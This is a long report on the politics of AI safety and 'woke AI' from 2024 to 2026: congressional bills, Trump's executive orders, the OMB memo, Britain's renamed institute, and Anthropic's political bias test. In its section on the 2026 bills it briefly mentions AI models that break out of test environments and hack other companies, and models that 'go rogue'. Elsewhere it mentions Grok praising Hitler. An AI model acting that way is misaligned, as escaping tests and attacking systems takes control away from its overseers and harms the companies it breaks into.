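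The same investigators wrote two reports about AI, which Harriet Hageman, a Republican on the subcommittee responsible, describes in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. The first, from February 2024, attacked the National Science Foundation for funding AI tools that could restrict online speech "at scale". Those tools were for policing what people post, which has little to do with how a chatbot answers questions. The subtitle of the second, "Censorship's Next Frontier", from December 2024, accused the federal government of trying to control AI itself to suppress free speech.

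A document from the Senate Commerce Committee made the same argument more briefly. It accused the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, of censoring social media, then warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were turning to AI. It advised members of Congress to remember CISA before they created any new agency to regulate AI. This repeats Andreessen's slippery slope argument. It is a reasonable caution about giving agencies vague powers, but it doesn't explain Gemini's mistake, which Google says it made on its own.

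### Senator Cruz's amendment

On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. The institute already existed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. Under the amended text (U.S. Senate, 2024), the institute would help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI but would gain no new enforcement powers. A related programme would have tested AI for dangers such as autonomous hacking and biological or nuclear threats. Four of the bill's co-sponsors were Republicans.

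Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, attached an amendment aimed at AI ethics. Transformer quoted its main provision, which directed the president to prohibit federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments". A disparate impact assessment checks, for example, whether a program that screens job applicants rejects one racial group far more often than another. IT Brew (2024) reported that the amendment also targeted AI that promotes the idea that the United States is racist.

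The committee adopted Cruz's amendment by voice vote, so there is no record of who supported it. A spokesperson for the Democrats said the chair had accepted it to avoid giving Cruz a platform and expected to fix the bill later. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought this was a serious misjudgement and wrote that the amendment "guts" Biden's order and any future federal action on AI. Cruz also offered several amendments that would have weakened Biden's order directly, but they failed, according to MeriTalk.

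None of this became law. The last action in the official record of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) was on 18 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

The amended bill fit the safety advocates' distinction, because it attacked equity assessments and kept the tests for weapons, but Cruz's opening statement makes it very unlikely that he accepted that distinction. In the statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* reprints, he said that rich AI entrepreneurs were exaggerating "existential dangers" that were "all theoretical", and placing former employees in government to write the rules. He then mocked the idea that a new bureaucracy would stop AI from spreading disinformation, promoting bias, speeding up climate change and annihilating the human race.

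Cruz treated both bias and extinction as excuses for regulation. The amended bill also gained a section on auditing "temporary fellows", which fits his complaint about company staff in government. He did distinguish harms that people had already suffered, such as fake pornographic images of real people, from harms he considered speculative, and extinction falls in the second group.

### The repeal of Biden's order

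Republicans repeated Trump's promise in their July 2024 platform. Fortune (2024) reported that they called Biden's order dangerous and said it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". They instead supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It instructed officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, but Fortune (2025) noted that the new order didn't name any policy that was holding back American AI.

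Biden's order addressed discrimination, but it also required companies to tell the government about safety tests on their most powerful models. Trump removed both together. In 2022, the "safety theater" post had expressed the fear that a shared name would lead to something like this. The repeal only partly supports that fear, because the platform also criticized the order as hindering innovation, and investors who opposed regulation had wanted the reporting rule gone for that reason alone.

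### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance addressed world leaders and technology executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris, in what the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported was his first major policy speech in office. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities as keeping American AI ahead of the rest of the world, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and making sure AI helped workers.

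Vance's best-known line in the speech, quoted in The Spectator's *Read*, was that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". According to The European Conservative's *JD Vance Chides von der Leyen for Censorship and Overregulation*, he also recalled the failed image generators, saying they had tried to convince users that George Washington was Black and that soldiers in the First World War were women. He said people might laugh at this now but should remember the lesson.

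When he discussed internet safety, Vance said that stopping a predator from preying on a child was quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He did not draw a similar distinction within AI safety between rules about opinions and tests for biological weapons. He suggested that when a large, established company asks for safety regulation, people should wonder whether the company is the one that benefits. Andreessen had made the same argument about "bootleggers" in 2023.

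### NIST and the AI Action Plan

Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from an agreement with outside researchers who worked with its AI Safety Institute. The new version asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he kept the institute's work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

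Cruz also used the phrase "woke AI" against regulation in general. That summer he tried to pass a measure to stop states from regulating AI. When it failed, PBS reported, he blamed, among others, left-wing groups that he accused of trying to "mandate woke AI" through the laws of Democratic states. He did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the measure.

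The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. The plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guide to managing AI risks. It also called for the government to buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias". But the administration was willing to fund much of what older safety researchers wanted, provided it was not labeled as safety work. The plan recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems, and government tests of the most advanced models for threats to national security.

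### "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government"

Trump signed this order the same day. He announced it at an event co-hosted by the All-In Podcast, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. David Sacks, an investor and one of the podcast's hosts, was then Trump's adviser on AI.

Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, published in the Federal Register in 2025, covers only the AI models that the government buys. In it, Trump accepts that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but argues that it has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. He presents DEI as the worst example.

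The order doesn't name Google or Gemini, but its first example is plainly the Gemini images. It describes a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes the changes to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. The motive is roughly right, but the mechanism is doubtful, since the reports on Gemini described a separate program that rewrote users' requests. The second example is a model that would not produce images celebrating white people's achievements but would do so for other races. The third is a model's answer that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

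All the examples in the order offend conservatives. The order doesn't mention that Grok had publicly praised Hitler two weeks before Trump signed it, although this would have been a good example of an unreliable model with a political slant.

Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't distort answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

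A seller can satisfy the order's neutrality rule by disclosing the model's system prompt, written specifications or test results. If Google had published an instruction to vary the race of people in pictures whenever a user didn't specify it, that would probably have satisfied the neutrality rule, because users could have read the instruction. A picture of an Asian woman in a German uniform in 1943 would still have violated the accuracy rule if the user wanted an accurate picture. The accuracy rule therefore addresses Gemini's actual mistake better than the neutrality rule does.

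The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. Graham and colleagues found that even bland training examples can shift a model's politics, so a company could bias its model by accident and truthfully tell the government that it had not done so intentionally.

The neutrality rule is rather partisan, because the only dogma it names, DEI, belongs to the president's opponents. The order's definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which few people would defend. It also includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are subjects of academic research as well as political slogans. A model can still explain these ideas when asked, but a cautious company might decide it is safest to avoid them.

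Whether this is censorship depends partly on how companies respond. By Scott Alexander's definition, a government that chooses its own software isn't censoring anyone. But maintaining a separate model for one customer is expensive. If a company changes its public chatbot to keep its federal contracts, the government will have influenced what the chatbot's other users read.

New federal contracts for language models must require sellers to comply with both principles. If a seller breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller the cost of removing the model.

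### How the budget office applied the order

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to write detailed instructions. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them three weeks late, on 11 December, as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). They restated both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI" from the second, which made it more neutral than the original.

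The memo mostly requires paperwork. An agency buying a language model must ask the seller for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and its risks, guidance for users, and a way for users to complain about biased or untruthful answers. Large AI companies already publish most of this.

An agency that wants more information can ask about the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the seller's own tests for bias. One kind of test compares a model's responses to paired political prompts, such as requests for a poem praising Joe Biden and another praising Donald Trump, which ChatGPT treated differently in 2023. Agencies may also ask whether a company trained its model abroad or changed it to comply with a foreign government's rules. But Vought did not set a minimum score for models, and he told agencies to avoid demanding secrets such as a model's weights,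 the numbers it learned in training.

He also recognised that political neutrality is irrelevant to many uses. He wrote that truth-seeking will probably matter more for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

The rules don't apply to national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to follow them there where practicable. They also don't apply to a contractor's use of a chatbot for office work, or strictly to models that an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence. Agencies only have to use the guidance for image generators "where practicable", a looser standard than for text generators, even though Gemini's pictures were the order's leading example.

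Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They are supposed to change existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Later that month, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts too little scrutiny. The first criticism seems particularly strong because a company that designs its own test for bias can choose questions its model answers well.

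Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists the memo as in force from 11 March 2026. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

### Whether safety advocates fed the backlash

AI safety writers complained for years that AI ethics was politics and that companies were calling censorship "safety". Republicans later made much the same complaints, but there is little evidence that they got them from the safety writers.

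The order, Vought's memo and Cruz's opening statement do not cite any safety writer or use phrases like "notkilleveryoneism" or "safety theater". The order does call DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI", but "existential threat" is a common phrase in American politics. The officials also ignored the main point of the complaint, since a politician persuaded by Eliezer Yudkowsky would have dropped the content rules and worried more about extinction. Cruz ridiculed both the content rules and the fear of extinction, Vance dismissed "safety" without distinguishing between kinds, and NIST deleted "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the same document.

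Conservative anger over social media explains the politicians' language much better. The House investigators used the word "censorship" for events in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and used it again when they moved on to AI. Trump had also promised to ban AI censorship before Gemini generated any images.

Musk is another likely source. He was calling AI "woke" in December 2022, and by June 2024 he was leading an effort to make "AI safety" mean removing limits on what AI could say, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*. In May 2024, he said AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth was politically incorrect. The order's first principle closely resembles that statement. Rationalists also value truth-seeking, and Musk shares their fear of powerful AI, so he may have passed on some of their ideas. But unlike Yudkowsky, who wanted to restore the original meaning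 of "safety", Musk wanted to give it yet another.

The Associated Press reported that Sacks credited Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist known for campaigning against DEI, with helping to define the word "woke" in the order. Rufo's opposition to DEI did not depend on AI safety researchers.

Investors are the most plausible link between the safety writers and the politics of "woke AI". Andreessen repeated the safety writers' story about the stolen word in his June 2023 essay. He endorsed Trump in 2024, and both Cruz and Vance later made arguments like his about companies that ask for regulation. But the safety writers gave him at most a useful anecdote. He said he had learned about censorship from the fights over social media, and the idea that businesses use regulation against their competitors is much older than AI.

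Their distinction may have had more influence on the parts of AI policy that survived. The Action Plan removed DEI from NIST's guide but kept tests for dangerous capabilities, which is close to what many safety advocates wanted. But national security officials had their own reasons to want those tests, and four Republican senators had already backed a bill in 2024 that included them.

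## Safety advocates separate catastrophic risk from speech

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, people working on catastrophic risk faced a government whose leaders often described AI safety as an excuse for censorship. Some safety advocates tried to persuade Republicans that preventing a catastrophe had nothing to do with policing what chatbots say. Britain's AI Safety Institute made a similar point by changing its name. By the end of 2026, a few Republicans in Congress were backing laws on advanced AI, though a series of alarming incidents probably persuaded them more than any change in vocabulary did.

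### AE Studio's pitch to Republicans

That November, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, published *Making a conservative case for alignment* on LessWrong. Its staff had spent months meeting Republican policymakers, congressional staff and think tank researchers. In the company's survey earlier that year, fewer than 2% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers surveyed had described themselves as conservative.

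The advocates mainly argued that conservatives want to preserve a civilisation's institutions and values, and that an AI that disempowered humanity would destroy both. In meetings they first explained how little anyone understands about what happens inside an AI model, then gave examples of weak security at leading AI companies and warned that China could steal the technology. They held back their own proposals until the listener was worried. By their account, policymakers then began suggesting solutions themselves, such as more money for the American AI Safety Institute.

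AE Studio asked for a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with money for unusual approaches to alignment. The company works on such approaches itself. It disclosed this in a footnote and said it had at first been reluctant to lobby for them.

The post said the left had "all-too-often conflated existential risk with concerns about bias", and warned that the right might dismiss all safety work as "woke AI" posturing. It contrasted serious preparation for advanced AI with attempts to "just make AI woke". Republicans could therefore keep all their complaints about Gemini and still worry about losing control of AI. The post said that avoiding catastrophe was not a partisan goal, but it took the Republican side on AI ethics, calling Kamala Harris's remarks on existential risk "DEI-flavored".

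The staff reported that Republicans had several "oh shit, this seems like a big deal" moments. This is their own account of private meetings, and they gave no names. A congressional aide's concern also doesn't mean that a member of Congress will vote accordingly.

### Objections from other safety advocates

The post told Republicans that alignment "doesn't require slowing progress". One LessWrong commenter thought that this was probably false and that saying it to lawmakers did harm.

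The commenter objected that the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, can't be negative under the usual definition. AE Studio had hoped for a negative tax, meaning methods that make a system safer and more capable at once. Suppose the cheapest known way to build a system of a certain ability costs $100 million, and somebody then finds a way to build an aligned system of the same ability for $90 million. The cheapest way to build any system of that ability now costs $90 million too, so the tax is zero and can't go lower.

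This is partly a dispute about wording, because a tax of zero would be good enough. His more serious argument was that training today's chatbots to be more helpful mostly improves their ability to do what people want, which is why companies can sell the result. A superintelligent system would be able to behave well, but the difficulty is getting it to do so, and he saw no reason to expect that companies would profit from solving that problem. He thought AI would very likely have to slow down, under serious regulation, and called the pitch "wishful thinking and poor expectation management". He would have bet at ten to one that Republicans would accept safety with a tax before researchers found a way to make the most dangerous systems safe without one.

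AE Studio seems to have believed what it told lawmakers, so "dishonest" would be too strong. But *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to slow down. A Republican who had accepted safety on the understanding that it would never slow anything down would have had good reason to feel misled.

Another commenter liked the outreach but worried about an AI Manhattan Project. He thought members of Congress who sincerely cared about safety might create one, but its director might spend the money on making AI more powerful.

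A third reader objected to any mention of conservatives. He thought that naming any party or ideology would make the subject more partisan, as had happened with masks during Covid. He compared the authors to a bug in a glue trap that puts down another leg to pull itself free, and said they should make good arguments without mentioning politics and send them to whoever was in power. AE Studio answered that the bug was already stuck, because people on the left had been adding unrelated social causes to AI safety for almost a year and the right had noticed.

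It's hard to correct a belief that AI safety is left-wing without mentioning the left. But AE Studio could have corrected it without calling other people's research "woke".

The most useful reply came from a self-described moderate who voted for conservatives and doubted that AI was very dangerous. He said that in public discussion "alignment" seemed to mean aligning an AI with the left-leaning company that made it instead of with its user, and asked why a conservative should want that. He avoided asking chatbots some questions because he expected "leftist rhetoric", and he considered this an alignment failure that nobody in the field cared about. He was wrong that nobody cared, since Zvi Mowshowitz had complained at length about Gemini's answers. But his reply shows how little an interested reader had heard of the distinction between catastrophic risk and speech, two years after the "safety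 theater" post called for companies to make it.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a UK government (2025) letter to a parliamentary committee, he wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and that it would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It is plausible that he also wanted to please the Americans, because three days before the announcement JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

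Kyle's examples of security risks were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Trust and safety teams have dealt with the last two for decades, and neither could end civilisation. His examples did not include loss of control over an AI, which many safety researchers fear most. His division was therefore closer to one between harms that almost every voter wants the government to stop and harms that voters argue about, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky and AE Studio wanted to separate catastrophes from everything else.

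Officials disagreed slightly about whether anything had changed. Kyle told the UK Parliament in a written statement that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that his department dealt with bias and free speech elsewhere. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start", Fortune (2025) reported. But according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, the department also said that the institute would "no longer" focus on bias, which implies that it had done so before.

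Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned". A critical statement in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* pointed out that the government had earlier promised to tackle a wider range of harms through the institute, and that it was now unclear who would do so. The statement also cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which found that AI can amplify social and political biases and cause discrimination. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, is also one of the best-known people warning about extinction, which is good evidence that activists aren't the only people who worry about bias.

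The research group AI Now had a different worry, about military and intelligence use of advanced AI. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* drew attention to the UK institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, which AI Now took as a turn towards such use. AI Now warned that these systems could themselves threaten national security because attackers can exploit them. A "security" institute might also find it harder to ask its partners whether an army should use a model at all, which a "safety" institute would presumably have asked.

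The critics were right that moving a subject to another office is an easy way to drop it. But an institute that specialises in testing models for weapons knowledge is not obviously the best place to investigate unfair hiring software. Whether Britain abandoned work on bias depends on what Kyle's department did with it afterwards, not on the institute's new name.

When Howard Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the US AI Safety Institute's name in June 2025, he said it would focus on "demonstrable risks", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). That focus is awkward for people worried about extinction, because nobody can demonstrate a loss of control over a superintelligence in advance. Lutnick also wanted the institute to study "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems. That influence includes what foreign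 chatbots tell their users, so the American government was still interested in what chatbots say.

### State laws and the "woke AI" order

Congress soon voted on a measure that mattered more to safety groups than any name, a 2025 Republican proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the measure to make compliance a condition of receiving money from a federal broadband programme, hoping this would satisfy the rules on what a budget bill may contain.

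The measure threatened several state bills on the most advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan and found that all three would make major developers publish "Safety and Security Protocols" explaining how they assess and reduce risks. Publishing these protocols would not require a company to change a chatbot's opinions.

On 1 July the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The vote is weak evidence that Republicans had come to fear an AI catastrophe. The ban would also have stopped states from making laws about children's use of chatbots or fake pornographic images, and many Republicans dislike federal interference with states on any subject.

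Trump signed his order against "woke AI" three weeks later. It covered the political slant of models that the government buys and did not affect tests for weapons, so people concerned with catastrophe had little reason of their own to fight it, but civil rights groups did. "There is no such thing as woke AI," said Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference (2025), a coalition of civil rights organisations. She distinguished AI that discriminates and gives biased answers from AI that works for real people.

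Her reply makes the useful point that bias is often just a fault in a product. If hiring software rejects qualified applicants because of their race, it is doing its job badly. But a model can also have a political slant, as Google's Sergey Brin had admitted about Gemini.

AE Studio treated "woke AI" as a real but less serious subject, while Montoya-Boyer rejected the term entirely. Anyone hoping to work with both Republicans and civil rights groups would have had to avoid the term.

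### The appeal to social conservatives

Some outreach instead tied the danger of AI to conservative complaints about culture. In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor long active in AI safety debates, told the National Conservatism conference in Washington that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

Miller began with extinction but said many listeners seemed oddly unconcerned about it, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He warned that AI tutors would teach children "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values". He wanted to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide and asked the audience to treat its developers as traitors. He used conservatives' anger about speech to interest them in catastrophic risk, rather than telling them the two were separate subjects.

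He had a receptive audience. *The right's looming war over AI*, an opinion article in the Christian magazine WORLD, described a "gaping chasm" between the "tech right" and social conservatives. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, told the same conference that nobody understood the dangers of AI, and the crowd applauded.

LessWrong readers argued about whether to accept conservatives as allies. One compared the situation to America's alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when the two countries needed to agree only about the enemy. A sceptic replied that many of the conservatives' complaints were mainly about AI disagreeing with them politically. He argued that a company could satisfy those people by selling a right-wing chatbot, which would do nothing to prevent extinction. He also thought the movement was more loyal to Trump than to any principle, so the alliance could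 end if Trump changed his mind.

The sceptic's first argument is hard to answer, because Grok already existed and the "woke AI" order had just offered conservatives much of what they wanted from chatbots without slowing AI. Miller's approach may still have won over people who would never have listened to a talk only about extinction, but it gave them reasons for concern that a company could easily remove.

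### The bills of 2026

In 2026, several Republicans sponsored bills aimed specifically at catastrophe. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws, according to the legal research group LawAI. He finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had motivated her.

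The draft Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he opposed the override, partly because states had done "far more" on child safety and consumer protection.

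Steinhauser's objection mixed the subjects that safety advocates had spent two years separating. The bill focused on the dangers his group cared about most, but he criticised it for what it would do to laws about other harms. This was probably good politics as well as a sincere view, since voters who have never thought about superintelligence may still want to keep a law that protects their children.

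On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on the most advanced models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post welcoming the bill, lists four more sponsors, bringing the total to three Republicans and three Democrats. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the country ahead in AI. The Alliance for a Better Future praised the bill in almost the same terms in a statement that Capitol Releases reprinted. AE Studio had recommended a similar combination of safety and national leadership in 2024.

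Progress on the bills then slowed. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Lau and colleagues also reported that Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", then on 29 September signed an accord with the heads of AI companies on the safety of advanced models.

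Trump's two positions in one month give some support to the LessWrong sceptic who had warned against relying on him. His party was no more consistent. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee that handles most technology bills, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). That demand concerns loss of control, and conservatives would be unlikely to mistake it for a rule on speech, such as one about pronouns.

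By 4 December there were three serious bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) noted in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none would override stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version of the FRONTIER Act, though Trahan said they were still talking. The only bill involving a Republican was the SAFE AI Act, a draft by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy.

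| Proposal | Named Republican backers | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | 1 | Overrides them for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 3 | Sets a uniform national standard |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | 0 | Allows stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | 0 | Allows stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | 1 | Allows stronger state laws |

The pattern suggests that the parties now disagree more about who should regulate AI than about whether a catastrophe is possible. But the numbers are tiny, and the bills differ in other ways. All three December bills would let the government block dangerous models, so Republicans might have withheld support because of that power rather than the state laws.

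Maloy's support is therefore more striking than one Republican's would normally be. The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended things their models do to other people, and let the government limit how quickly models' abilities grow. AE Studio had told Republicans they would not need to accept such limits. Maloy's acceptance of them slightly supports the commenter who thought the party more flexible than AE Studio did. But the bill is still a draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

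In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said that companies building the most powerful systems should show they have "done their homework", that someone outside the company should check their work, and that Utah should be free to set its own safeguards. She didn't mention extinction among her reasons, and a conservative could make the same argument about a chemical plant. Jacobs spoke of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and Beyer also cited recent incidents.

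None of the three mentioned bias or censorship, even to deny an interest in them. They may not have needed to, because an AI that breaks into a company's computers is a problem for both Republicans and Democrats, and is hard to confuse with a chatbot that expresses opinions people dislike. If such incidents were what changed minds, AE Studio's examples of poor security were probably more persuasive than its remarks about "woke" AI.

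Voters may push both parties further. Hashim and colleagues reported that a poll for Transformer found voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. The overall result can hide a gap between the parties, however. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, argued in Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Trahan argued that her own party should act before the 2028 election.

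One LessWrong commenter predicted that AI safety would become partisan by 2028 whatever its advocates did, because in American politics every subject that enough people care about eventually does. With Democrats due to take control of Congress in January 2027, Republicans will have an easy reason to oppose whatever passes. But the White House's own safety measures complicate the prediction. Its new Super Intelligence Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and the Trump administration already practices, in effect, the pre-release approval that the Democrats' MONITOR Act would require.

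## The "woke" charge against Anthropic

While safety advocates were telling Republicans that catastrophic risk had nothing to do with policing speech, the Trump administration came into conflict with Anthropic, which seemed well placed to support their case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and he and his colleagues started the company out of concern about the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic also sold its Claude models to the military and published tests of whether they treated both political sides fairly. Trump still called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in February 2026, during a dispute about weapons and surveillance.

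### David Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Lee (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Clark was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media, and wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building.

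David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X on 14 October, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when a company gets the government to write rules that suit it and burden its competitors. Andreessen had said much the same about "bootleggers" in 2023, but Sacks worked in the White House and was naming one company.

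Sacks also connected the company with "woke AI", 404 Media reported. This is a different accusation from exaggerating the danger of AI to burden startups, which would be greedy but not necessarily left-wing. Clark's fear of a mysterious creature also has no obvious connection with what a chatbot says about race or sex. The most likely link is state law, which Ted Cruz had already called a route to woke AI, since Anthropic had supported a California bill, SB 53. But SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, which has little to do with a chatbot's opinions.

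Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company.

On 21 October, Amodei (2025) answered both accusations in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed areas where Anthropic and the Trump administration agreed, including the AI Action Plan and a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a strong reply to the charge about startups, since few earn that much.

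Amodei cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less politically biased than most other major companies' models. He also cited a Stanford study from May, in which users rated many rival models as more biased than Anthropic's. He added that no model was balanced in every reply and that anyone could pick out answers to make one look slanted. The two studies are good evidence against the claim that Claude was unusually biased, but they don't show that it was neutral, because a model can be less biased than its rivals and still be biased. Amodei also naturally chose studies that helped his case.

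In response to Sacks, Amodei argued that Anthropic was sound on both political bias and catastrophic risk, when he could have said they were separate subjects. His approach was probably better business for a company with so many government customers. In December he met administration officials and senators from both parties in Washington. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described the meetings as an attempt to repair relations with the White House.

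### How Anthropic tests for political bias

Anthropic published an automated test of political even-handedness on 13 November, about three weeks after Amodei's statement. Fortune (2025) discussed the announcement in the context of the administration's campaign over "woke AI", and the timing makes a connection plausible. But according to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company had been training its models to be politically balanced since early 2024 and had reported results from a manual version of the test since February 2025, well before Sacks's attack.

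The test starts with two requests that differ only in their politics, such as one for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policies and one in favour of the Republicans'. Anthropic used 1,350 of these pairs, covering 150 topics in American politics and nine types of request, including persuasive essays, funny stories and summaries of the research behind a position.

Anthropic then used a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a grader to compare the two answers. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader can rate the first answer as better, the second as better, or the two as similarly helpful. It considers evidence and persuasiveness for essays, and originality and craft for stories.

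The grader assigns probabilities to three choices, which are the first answer, the second answer and "similarly helpful". A pair counts as even-handed if "similarly helpful" gets more than 50%. A model's score is the percentage of its pairs that count as even-handed.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Tested with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
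| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic considered the top four roughly equal, so its own test put Musk's Grok level with Claude, four months after Grok had publicly praised Hitler. The test measures only whether a chatbot writes equally good essays for both parties on request, and a chatbot that does so can still say something appalling unprompted. The score also doesn't show whether the left or the right got the better essay when a pair fails, which Sacks would presumably have wanted to know.

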